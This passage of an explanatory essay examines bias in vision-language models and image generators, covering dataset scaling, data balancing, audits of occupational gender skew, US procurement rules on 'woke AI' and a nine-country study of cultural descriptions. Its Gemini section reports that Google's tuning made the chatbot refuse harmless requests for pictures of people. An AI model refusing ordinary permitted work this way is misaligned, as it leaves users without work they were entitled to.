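| Naming objects in Dollar Street | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Choosing the right Telugu caption | 3.6% | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Accuracy gap between world regions (points) | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
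| Accuracy gap between rich and poor homes (points) | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Choosing "male" for a random picture | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no statistically significant difference on standard benchmarks such as ImageNet and COCO, which Wang and colleagues describe as Western-centric, but it significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity. The clearest gains were on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world. The task was to identify where each photograph came from, given ten labelled examples of each place. The middle-sized model's accuracy fell slightly from 36.4 per cent with 1 billion pairs to 35.9 per cent with 10 billion, then rose to 41.7 per cent with 100 billion.

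The same tenfold increase in data made the largest model about one percentage point better at naming the objects in Dollar Street, and the middle-sized model about one point worse. To place a kitchen in the right country, a model must have learned something about how kitchens differ, so the gain in locating photographs is evidence of wider coverage. It is much weaker evidence that the model works better for people in that country. Wang and colleagues also built the image-processing parts of their models into PaliGemma, which writes captions and answers questions, and found no consistent benefit from the larger datasets.

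### Which biases shrink

Wang and colleagues conclude that 100 billion pairs reduce error disparities between groups, and their figures support this for world regions. On GeoDE, a set of everyday objects photographed in six regions, the gap between the regions with the highest and lowest accuracy narrowed in all three models when the data grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs. It fell from 5.5 points to 4.4 in the smallest model and from 4.0 to 2.8 in the middle-sized one. In the smallest model, though, more of the narrowing came from a fall in accuracy on European pictures (94.0 to 93.3 per cent) than from a rise on African ones (88.4 to 88.8).

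The much larger gap between rich and poor homes hardly changed. Even with 100 billion pairs, the largest model correctly named 34.1 per cent of objects from the poorest group of Dollar Street homes and 66.1 per cent from the richest.

Gender bias did not decrease either. When the models had to label a random ImageNet picture "male" or "female", they chose "male" about 85 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the dataset. Wang and colleagues also gave them photographs of faces with pairs of jobs, such as nurse and doctor or secretary and manager. The models assigned the jobs differently to men and women, and the extra data did not reduce the difference.

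Suppose that 90 per cent of the nurses pictured on the web are women. The share of women will usually fall within two percentage points of that figure in a random sample of 1,000 pictures of nurses, and within 0.2 of a point in a sample of 100,000. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same lopsided figure. A photograph of a face contains no evidence of whether the person is a nurse, so a model required to predict the person's job will tend to follow the frequencies in its training data.

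Error gaps are different because the correct answer is usually visible. With enough examples, a model can learn to recognise a clay stove as a stove, just as, in the allocation formula for face data, a group's error falls as the number of images of that group grows.

There is evidence that models absorb such frequencies. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to find and label nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, and counted how often men and women appeared in pictures whose text mentioned particular categories of people. A straight-line formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is a correlation, and it leaves a substantial part of the bias unexplained, but it is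 what one would expect if the models learned associations largely from the data.

A broader comparison from July 2026 fits the same distinction. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available models on two tasks with misleading clues. In one, the models had to tell whether a celebrity had blond hair, and the rare group was blond men. The other used artificial pictures of cars, some with a country vehicle pasted into a city street beside an urban object such as a traffic light. The study scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst.

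In both tasks, the right answer is visible in the picture, and models with more training data tended to do better, with correlations of 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars. Model size, measured by number of parameters, had almost no correlation with the result for cars (0.05). When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones did about four points worse on average, but individual comparisons split almost evenly between gains and losses.

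### Balancing the data

If associations come from frequencies in the data, changing those frequencies should weaken the associations. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues tested this in *CLIP the Bias* (2024) by training more than 150 models on original and rebalanced versions of an earlier WebLI dataset. They too found that bigger datasets did not reduce the models' preference for "male", and that longer training strengthened the link between gender and occupation. Three of them later worked on WebLI-100B, and both datasets came from the same company, so the two results are not fully independent.

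Their method gives each pair a chance *q* of staying in the dataset. It looks for chances that satisfy, as nearly as possible, a condition for every occupation:

average of *q* × (*s* − π) × *y* ≈ 0

Here *s* is 1 if the pair shows a woman and 0 otherwise, *y* is 1 if it involves the occupation, and π is the share of women the developer wants. The condition holds when women make up a share π of the remaining pairs for that occupation. If 90 of 100 pictures of nurses show women and the target is one half, the method could keep all ten pictures of men and ten of the pictures of women. Across the whole dataset, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could meet their conditions while keeping about 90 per cent of the pairs.

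Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the result by giving a model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asking which person had a certain job. With ordinary data, for the most skewed job on one set of faces, the gap between the two choices was 38.8 percentage points, so the model picked the favoured gender about 69 per cent of the time. Balancing cut the gap to 29.9 points, or about 65 per cent of the time. On two other sets of pictures, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points and from 28.4 to 20.5. For these associations, removing a carefully chosen tenth of the data narrowed the gaps, which a tenfold increase in data had not done. The remaining gaps are large, and the researchers call balancing "insufficient" on its own.

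One reason may be that associations can be indirect. A model might link pilots with men even after the developers have balanced the pictures of pilots, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men in other pictures. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried balancing such related items, including computers and briefcases. This reduced the general preference for "male" but strengthened the link between gender and occupation, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

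The timing of balanced data also matters. A model's preference for "male" depended mainly on the last data it trained on, even if that was only the final tenth of training. Its associations with occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A developer can therefore correct the preference for "male" late in training with fairly little balanced data, but needs balanced data from the beginning to have much effect on the occupational associations.

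Balancing made models better at sorting pictures into categories but worse at matching pictures with captions. With better-filtered data and a newer training method, both improved slightly. These results don't settle what π should be, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the target open because the right mix may depend on the context.

### A sample of what people publish

Google's researchers gave every pair a known chance of selection when they drew their subsets, as Neyman recommended. This makes the subsets representative only of the 100 billion pairs they came from, which are a sample of what people publish rather than of people. As with web text, a shop that publishes 10,000 product photographs can be counted 10,000 times, while a family that keeps its photographs on a phone is left out.

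The mix of languages differs greatly from that of the world's population. Hindi has several times as many speakers as Japanese, but it accounts for only 0.27 per cent of the pages behind WebLI-100B, compared with 8.75 per cent for Japanese. Wang and colleagues therefore class Hindi as a "low-resource" language.

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, measured which countries the pictures in three other large collections came from. They took English captions mentioning any of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, and used a language model to match place names in the captions to countries. They discarded pictures that did not show the thing mentioned. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48.0 per cent of the image-caption pairs they could locate, African countries 3.8 per cent and South American countries 1.8 per cent. A country's share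 correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82).

South America's share was 26.4 per cent in Spanish captions from one of the collections. Some of the pictures missing from English collections are therefore already on the web, and a developer could find them by collecting in more languages. However, the method can assign a location only to captions that name a place, and people writing for a local audience have little reason to name their country, so the true shares could differ from these estimates.

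Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between a country's share of the data and the diversity of its pictures, so more pictures of a country are not necessarily more varied. They also cite earlier work showing that web images from African countries often reflect Western perspectives. A collection could contain millions of pictures of Kenya and still mostly show what visitors thought worth photographing. The number of pictures of a place is therefore a poor guide to whose view of it they record, which matters when authenticity means fidelity to a group's life.

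### Rare languages and quality filters

A developer can also change the mix of languages directly. Wang and colleagues took seven languages (Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Māori, Swahili and Telugu) that together made up 0.8 per cent of the data and raised each to 1 per cent of the training examples. The original mix supplied the other 93 per cent.

With the full dataset, the middle-sized model's average accuracy at matching pictures and captions in these seven languages rose from 25.0 to 29.9 per cent. In the other languages it fell from 54.6 to 54.3 per cent, and the average error on Western benchmarks rose by 0.7 of a point. Collecting more of the web helped the seven languages less. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs without changing the mix raised their accuracy by only about two points, while rebalancing the 10-billion dataset raised it by five, to above the level reached with the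 ordinary 100-billion dataset.

The benefits varied by language. For Swahili, accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 20.5 to 34.2 per cent, but for Hindi it did not change. For Māori, accuracy at finding the picture that matched a caption rose from 0.4 to 3.8 per cent, still close to useless. Māori had accounted for about 0.001 per cent of pages, so raising its share to 1 per cent meant repeating the same material about a thousand times. Repeating examples gives them more weight but does not add words, places or objects that nobody has put on the web.

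Quality filters change the mix less obviously. Web text often has little to do with the picture beside it, so developers commonly use a trained model to score how well the two match and discard low-scoring pairs. Wang and colleagues compared three datasets of 5 billion pairs: a random English sample, English pairs that CLIP had scored highly, and pairs selected by a filter they had trained themselves.

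The CLIP filter slightly improved the average result on Western benchmarks, cutting the error from 23.2 to 22.1 per cent. But accuracy at locating Dollar Street photographs fell from 27.5 per cent with the random sample to 17.2 per cent with the CLIP filter and 12.2 per cent with the other one. The random and CLIP-filtered datasets were both in English, so language does not explain the difference between them. A likely explanation is that a filter gives low scores to good captions about things it has rarely met. If so, each filter passes on the gaps in its own training data. (Post-training can remove cultural content too, at a later stage.)

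Filtering did not make everything worse. The model trained on the random sample chose "male" for about 81 per cent of random pictures, and the one trained on CLIP-filtered data did so for about 64 per cent, though this figure varied considerably during training. Sarridis and colleagues report that curated datasets beat unfiltered ones of similar size by up to 25 points on the worst-served group.

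That figure deserves some caution because it compares the average car-test scores of models trained on one curated dataset (78.7 per cent) and one unfiltered dataset (54.1 per cent), and those models differ in other ways. Models trained on another curated dataset of about the same size averaged only 49.7 per cent. Filtered and unfiltered datasets of about a billion pairs from the same source allow a closer comparison. Models trained on either one averaged 62.0 per cent on cars, but on hair colour the models trained on filtered data averaged 81.1 per cent, compared with 52.7 per cent for those trained on unfiltered data.

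Differences between the tests may also partly explain the conflict with the Google results. A model does well on the misleading car pictures by ignoring the background, but the background may be the best clue to where a household photograph came from.

### The LAION audits

Before WebLI-100B, the best-known evidence on scale came from two public collections by the non-profit LAION. LAION-400M had 400 million image-caption pairs, and LAION-2B, the English part of its successor, had 2.3 billion. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) used pysentimiento, an automatic hate-speech detector, to check 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. A caption counted as a failure if the detector gave it a probability above one half of being hateful, targeted at a person or group, or aggressive.

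The failure rate, or the share of captions the detector flagged, was 0.298 per cent in the smaller collection and 0.344 per cent in the larger. By these central estimates, the larger collection had 46 more flagged captions in every 100,000, a relative increase of about 15 per cent. Birhane and colleagues give a deliberately cautious figure of nearly 12 per cent, which compares the low end of the estimate for the larger collection with the high end for the smaller.

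The detector analyzes only the captions, not the pictures. Birhane and colleagues found violent sexual text beside inoffensive images, and some hateful captions remained after removing the pictures that LAION's own image filter marked as unsafe. The detector also makes obvious mistakes. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the audit, includes among its examples an advertisement for a T-shirt with the slogan "shut up and be a don like nancy", which scored 0.559 for targeted speech. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but the comparison between the two collections is more trustworthy, provided that the detector errs about equally often in both.

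Even a real increase would not show that size caused it, because LAION-2B was also filtered less strictly than LAION-400M. Its makers lowered the minimum CLIP score, which measures how well picture and text match, from 0.3 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the change. The subsets of WebLI-100B, by contrast, were drawn at random, so they should all have nearly the same rate of hateful text.

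The earlier version of the audit also tested one model trained on each collection. Birhane and colleagues gave each model photographs of 597 people who had agreed to be in a research database, and had it label each photograph "human being" or one of seven offensive alternatives. The model trained on LAION-400M labelled 14.0 per cent of Black men and 21.2 per cent of Black women "criminal". For the model trained on LAION-2B, the figures were 77.4 and 41.3 per cent.

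These alarming results show that a larger dataset can come with a much worse association. But the test offered only one harmless label, "human being", which is an unusual caption for a portrait. The second model also trained for longer, on about 32 billion examples in total compared with roughly 13 billion for the first. In experiments by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, longer training alone strengthened associations between gender and occupation, so the jump cannot be attributed to dataset size alone.

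## Image generators: showing society as it is or as it should be

LAION-2B, the larger of the two audited collections, was also the source of the training pictures for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Judging a generator is harder than judging a model that labels pictures, because there is often no single right answer. If a user types "a chief executive", a picture of a man and a picture of a woman both fit the words, so neither is an error. A skew appears only when many pictures are compared with other figures, such as the shares of men and women who hold the job. Pictures of people at work are therefore a good test of the idea that a model that represents society accurately is unbiased.

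### How a generator copies, exaggerates or corrects a skew

If 70 per cent of the training pictures of chief executives show men, a generator that copies its data will show men about 70 per cent of the time. Other parts of the process can raise that share. Many generators have a setting called guidance, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, and strong guidance can result in nearly all the pictures showing men. Developers can lower the share by rebalancing the training data, tuning the finished model, or having software add a word such as "female" to some prompts before the generator receives them.

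*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial generators on 75 prompts, each describing a person at work without mentioning gender. A third of the jobs were stereotypically male, a third stereotypically female and a third neither. Each generator made one picture per prompt, and an AI model recorded whether the picture showed a man. A human checked 140 of these judgements and agreed with 135.

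| Share of men | Male-dominated jobs | Female-dominated jobs | Mixed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81.1% | 17.0% | 49.8% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96.0% | 4.0% | 40.0% |
| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 88.0% | 24.0% | 60.0% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64.0% | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| All 13 generators | 93.0% | 22.5% | 68.3% |

Compared with the workforce, Gen-4 exaggerated the gender skew of jobs in both directions and Nova Canvas reduced it. Contreras also gives each generator a single score for exaggeration, which is +43.8 per cent for Gen-4, −58.5 for Nova Canvas and +0.6 for Imagen 4 Fast. Imagen 4 Fast showed about seven points too many men in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, which exaggerated the skew in the former and reduced it in the latter. The two errors cancel out in the average, so its score is close to zero even though it did not match the workforce.

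The figures for single generators are rough because each is based on about 25 pictures, so one picture changes a figure by about four percentage points. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool, and used language models to look up the workforce figures. The paper also concludes that the generators under-represented men in female-dominated jobs, but its averages show men over-represented, with 22.5 per cent in the pictures against 17.0 per cent in the workforce.

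A larger audit of older, open models shows a general excess of men much more clearly. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Women make up almost exactly half of the American workforce, averaged over those occupations, but 76.4 per cent of the pictures showed men. Women are 82 per cent of American social workers, but they appeared in only 22 per cent of one version's pictures of social workers. A generator that exaggerated the stereotype would have shown too many women, so the shortage of women looks more like the general bias towards "male" that larger datasets did not remove from models that label pictures.

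The skew did not shrink steadily from one version to the next either. Men appeared in 77.0, 77.3, 81.0 and 70.1 per cent of pictures from the four versions, in order of release. The newest was the most balanced overall, but 98 per cent of its pilots were men, compared with 80 to 88 per cent in the earlier versions and 91 per cent in the workforce. Software again labelled the pictures, and one of the researchers checked only 50 by eye. The researcher agreed with the software on 48 of them, and an error rate like that could not produce gaps of this size.

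Two image generators can also give very different results for the same kind of request. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compares generated pictures with the Finnish workforce. For occupations that are gender-balanced in Finland, 48.4 per cent of Ideogram's pictures showed women, compared with 3.2 per cent of those from OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Even for jobs in which more than nine in ten Finnish workers are women, DALL·E 3 showed women less than half the time. Differences this large must come partly from developers' choices, though outside auditors cannot tell whether those choices concerned the training data or later steps.

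### Whether generators exaggerate their own data

All these audits compare generated pictures with a workforce. A generator's output could differ greatly from the workforce and still match the makeup of its training data exactly, if the data had the same skew. Checking whether it did requires looking at the training pictures.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for Stable Diffusion, whose training data was public. For each of 62 occupations they took 500 training pictures with the occupation in the caption. They then had the model make 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If *T* is the percentage of women in the training pictures and *G* the percentage in the generated ones, then for each occupation:

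amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Women appeared in 25 per cent of the training pictures of engineers and 10 per cent of the generated ones. The training pictures are 25 points from an even split and the generated pictures are 40 points from it, so the amplification is 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which suggests that the model made the bias in its data considerably worse.

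But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual. In the training data, captions specified gender for 68 per cent of pictures of female mechanics and 30 per cent of pictures of male mechanics. A prompt that just says "engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and only 10 per cent of the engineers in those pictures were women. The model reproduced the gender balance of those pictures. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the calculation with captions increasingly similar to the prompts.

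| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because more than half of the captions state the person's gender and the model only has to follow them. For captions without gender words, the amplification is 2.05 points. The 4.35-point average covers a wide range, from 1.11 for the prompt about a face to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" someone. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations in which the training pictures leaned towards one sex and the generated pictures towards the other, so their averages do not cover such reversals. Even so, around two thirds of the apparent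 amplification came from comparing prompts with captions of a different kind.

Despite this explanation, a user who types "engineer" still gets one woman in ten from a model trained on a collection that contained one in four. The explanation also complicates the usual remedy, because adding thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer" will raise the share of women in the data but may hardly change the pictures generated from the word "engineer" alone. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type, which would change what the model learns without adding pictures.

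### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to make pictures of people, then withdrew the feature within three weeks. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over an apparent refusal to make pictures of white people. *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are* (Silk, 2024) reports that requests for Nazi soldiers in 1943 produced people of several ethnic backgrounds in Nazi uniform, and that requests for a medieval British king produced equally unhistorical results.

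In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators. Raghavan added that its users lived all over the world and would probably not want to see only one ethnicity when they asked for football players. But the tuning did not account for prompts where showing a range of people was plainly wrong, and the model gradually became so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Google paused images of people while it worked on accuracy, and promised to test the feature extensively before restoring them.

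This is a company's account of its own mistake, and Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked, but the pictures support it. Photographs of German soldiers from 1943 overwhelmingly show white men, so a generator that followed its training data would have shown white men too. A shortage of data can't explain the refusals either, since web collections contain many images of white people. More representative training data would not have prevented either failure, because both arose in a later stage that overrode the data.

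The tuning, meant to counter one kind of bias, was itself an attempt at representation. Google's reference population was present-day users around the world, and Gemini applied it to prompts about wartime Germany and medieval Britain. In a staff note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that some of the resulting responses had "shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable".

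Generators get the past wrong in other ways too. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) made 30,000 images with three open models, using prompts that combined everyday activities with periods from the seventeenth century onwards. They found headphones in images set in the eighteenth century and a laptop in one set in the 1930s. They also report implausible mixes of race and sex, although they relied on language models to estimate what was plausible.

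### Three targets for "a chief executive"

Raghavan's post distinguishes prompts that leave the person open from those that specify a type of person or a historical setting. Few people would object to accuracy when the prompt is specific. Open prompts are harder because a "range" of people could mean different things. Pictures of chief executives, for example, might reasonably reflect the current mix of people in the job, the historical record, or an equal or aspirational mix.

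| Target | Reference | Women in 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Current shares | US chief executives, 2023 | 31 |
| Current shares | Heads of Fortune 500 companies | about 10 |
| Historical record | Heads of American railways in 1900 | practically none |
| Equal mix | Women and men in equal numbers | 50 |

*Current shares* requires a decision about whose shares to use, even though it sounds like the factual option. Gupta and Brown took the 31 per cent figure from American labour statistics, which include the heads of small firms. Silk's figure of about 10 per cent covers only the largest American companies. Someone in Helsinki or Nairobi would need different figures.

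A generator can match the share of women in a population and still show only men to someone who asks for a few pictures. If it matched the 31 per cent figure exactly, 23 per cent of users who asked for four pictures would see only men (0.69⁴ ≈ 0.23). With the Fortune 500 figure, 66 per cent would. If it always chose the more likely sex instead, no user would see a woman. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), which used 50 pictures for each profession, two of the four models produced only men as chief executives. If a model drew at random from chief executives in the American workforce, the chance of 50 men in a row would be about one in 100 million.

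The *historical record* becomes the target only when the user specifies a time and place, such as the boardroom of an American railway in 1900. Adding women to that boardroom would mislead viewers about who was excluded. The surviving record is also partial. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found that 93 per cent of one model's seventeenth-century scenes looked like engravings, and asking for photographic realism reduced this only to 83 per cent. The model had apparently learned what pictures from the period look like, and engravers did not portray a cross-section of the population.

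An *equal mix* suits a careers leaflet meant to show girls that the job is open to them. Women are 47.1 per cent of employed Americans, according to labour statistics quoted in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), so splitting the sexes evenly gives nearly the same result as matching all workers. For ethnic groups, the two methods give very different results. Equal numbers from each group would make a small minority as common as the majority, while matching the population would leave that minority out of most sets of four pictures.

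The right target depends on what the picture is for, which the prompt "a chief executive" doesn't specify. The developer must either choose a default or have the generator ask the user.

### The argument for the mirror, and the argument against

Silk presents the case for showing society as it is. If generated pictures greatly overstate how many large companies women run, people may not realise how unequal the situation is, and will be less prepared to change it. Silk also thinks that attention to biased data should not distract from the biased practices behind it, such as the policing that generates crime statistics.

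Another argument is that a developer who adjusts pictures without saying so applies one company's view of society to everyone who uses the product. Gemini's users discovered the tuning because it failed conspicuously. They might not have noticed a more skilful version, and those who disagreed with it would not have known to object.

Both arguments have force, but they assume that an uncorrected generator shows society as it is. A model that shows 50 male chief executives out of 50 also misleads people about the workforce, by suggesting that no women hold the job. Developers cannot avoid steering the output by leaving the data alone, because they have already chosen the collection, the filter and the guidance setting. They can publish the default and let users change it, which would answer most of the objection to hidden steering, whichever default they chose.

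Xiang also describes AI as a mirror, but draws a different conclusion. A globally representative dataset keeps the mirror from distorting society, yet even a perfect mirror reflects society's injustices. If a generator always shows chief executives as men, it may entrench the stereotype, and the effect will grow as people use its pictures in films and other media.

Xiang's case depends on distinguishing prediction from decision. Accurate data about an unjust society can help predict who will be re-arrested, but who should be refused bail is a moral question that the prediction doesn't settle. American life insurers in the 1880s confused the two when they treated past Black mortality as permanent and as sufficient reason to pay Black policyholders less. An image generator does something similar when it turns the share of women who have held a job into a rule about what a person in that job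 looks like.

The comparison is limited because the insurers decided how much money families received, while a picture of a chief executive does not by itself determine any outcome. The picture can cause harm only by influencing what viewers believe, and Xiang presents this as a danger rather than a measured effect.

Correction also needs a standard. Xiang answers the charge of tampering with the truth by arguing that every model is already an approximation, so reducing bias means correcting existing errors in a fairer direction. The example is an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed. Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated their risk too low. Xiang's reply works well in this case, because patients have a real level of need and the algorithm was wrong about it. It works less well for the chief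 executive. Moving from 31 to 50 per cent is a choice about what to show, because the 31 per cent figure is not a measurement error. The injustice behind the current share is a good reason not to treat it as the correct answer, but it does not determine which mix should replace it.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has taken the side of accuracy, at least for what it buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, gives as an example a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. It does not name Gemini. The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

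- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

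The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". This plainly covers the Viking images. It is less clear how it applies to the prompt "a chief executive", since a request for a picture is not obviously a factual question and the order doesn't specify a population whose shares would count as neutral. Making half of the chief executives women by default might be manipulation, but so might adjusting a generator that shows only men until 31 per cent of its chief executives are women.

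In practice the order applies mainly to text, because it defines a language model as one that produces natural-language responses. Its leading example, however, concerns pictures. The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies buying image tools to follow it "where practicable". For language models, agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks. They may also ask for items such as the standing instructions that shape the model's answers and the results of bias tests. European and Chinese rules, by contrast, include requirements for the training data. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance bans no particular model and requires only information.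 This approach is fairly close to the remedy of an open default.

Individual agencies have gone further. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that requires suppliers to test for ideological and demographic bias. The department can withhold payment if they don't correct a failure in time.

By late 2026 the wording varied between agencies. By August, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to parts of a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles"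 and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend its use at any time. On 20 October the Pentagon issued its own contract templates, with a memo in which it kept the original principles and called compliance mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

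## Descriptions of national cultures: checking outputs against what residents say

An auditor can compare generated pictures of chief executives with labour statistics, but there are no equivalent statistics on the make-up of Japanese culture. Checking whether a chatbot describes Japan faithfully therefore requires asking people in Japan. Researchers at Google did this for nine countries in an April 2026 study. It is the most direct test yet of authenticity, in the sense of fidelity to how a group lives, though its result depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question and counted the answers.

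### The nine-country study

The residents' answers come from a survey of 5,629 adults in 13 countries, which van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*. An open-ended question asked which cultural artefacts, practices or other attributes people considered most important. A French respondent listed bread, wine, cheese, berets and a complaining tone of voice. A German wrote "Berlin wall", and a Brazilian "accents".

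For *Cultural Authenticity*, van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) took the answers from Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea and proceeded as follows:

1. A language model sorted the answers under 11 aspects of culture: architecture and physical spaces, performance and art, fashion, events, food, important figures, communication, religious rituals, sports, social customs, and values and beliefs. The team checked a sample of 258 answers and found 97 per cent of the labels accurate.
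2. Each aspect's share of a country's labels became its weight for that country.
3. The team put 85 prompts, such as "Describe Japan to me", to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five times each. This produced 425 responses per country from each model.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the models under test, noted which aspects each response mentioned. An aspect's share of all the mentions became its weight in that model's description of the country.

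| Residents' weights (%) | Brazil | France | India | Japan | South Korea | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 31.7 | 35.7 | 48.4 | 55.6 | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| Social customs | 18.3 | 10.0 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Food | 10.8 | 14.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Communication | 3.2 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Religious rituals | 3.0 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

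The weights that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the aspects matched residents' weights less closely for countries that were culturally more distant from the United States. Gemini showed no significant trend. GPT-4o had the best fit for France, Italy and Mexico, Gemini had the best fit for the other six countries, and Claude generally had the worst. All three models weighted the aspects fairly evenly, much as an encyclopedia does.

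For each country and aspect, van Liemt and colleagues measured a model's error by subtracting the weight residents gave the aspect from the weight the model gave it. The errors were almost the same from model to model, with correlations between 0.968 and 0.977. The researchers infer that the models share a bias because they all learned from similar web pages that favour outsiders' perspectives. They liken the result to the "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for visitors' attention to whatever is striking and easy to consume. If they are right, switching to another company's model would do little to reduce the bias.

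### Why the errors agree

The high correlations do not establish a shared bias, because the same residents' weights go into every model's errors. Suppose there are only four aspects of culture, and two models describe a country like this:

| | Buildings | Food | Customs | Festivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Model A | 27 | 23 | 26 | 24 |
| Model B | 23 | 27 | 24 | 26 |
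| Model A's error | −33 | +3 | +16 | +14 |
| Model B's error | −37 | +7 | +14 | +16 |

The two models rank the four aspects in opposite orders, and the correlation between their weights is −1, but the correlation between their errors is 0.99. This is because both models give the four aspects nearly equal weight, so each model's error on an aspect is roughly a constant minus the residents' weight for that aspect.

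The same thing could easily have happened in the real study. Suppose residents' weights have a standard deviation of *r* across the aspects, and each model deviates from an even split independently of the others, with a standard deviation of *s*. The correlation between two models' errors will then be about *r*² ÷ (*r*² + *s*²). For the residents' average weights, *r* is 12 percentage points, mostly because architecture has a much higher weight than any other aspect. If *s* is two points, the formula gives 0.97. Three models that share only a tendency to cover all aspects about equally would therefore produce roughly the reported figure.

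Van Liemt and colleagues also calculated the correlations across countries for each aspect separately, which removes the large constant gap for architecture. The average correlation then fell to 0.82, and the correlation for events was only 0.35.

The models all tend to cover everything, but this does not necessarily come from their training data. Many of the 85 prompts ask for "everything" the model knows about a country, whereas the survey asked for what mattered most. Van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge this difference and defend it by saying that their prompts resemble real requests. That is a fair reason to test such prompts, but an even spread of topics is the natural response to them.

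The scoring shifts the results in the same direction. A response counts once for architecture whether it has one sentence on temples or ten paragraphs. An aspect's weight therefore cannot exceed 1 divided by the average number of aspects per response. For architecture to reach its Japanese weight of 55.6 per cent, a model would have to average no more than about 1.8 aspects per response (1 ÷ 0.556). Any sensible answer to "tell me everything you know about Japan" would cover more than that.

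Residents' answers were labelled under a different procedure. Its printed instructions are to choose the *one* category that fits best, although some of the published examples have several labels. The final weights appear to use one label per answer, since India's percentages convert into whole numbers of labels that add up to 514, the number of Indian respondents. One Japanese respondent listed shrines, temples, visits to graves, the Obon festival and New Year customs. Under a one-label rule, that answer would count towards a single aspect, while a chatbot's response with the same list would count towards several.

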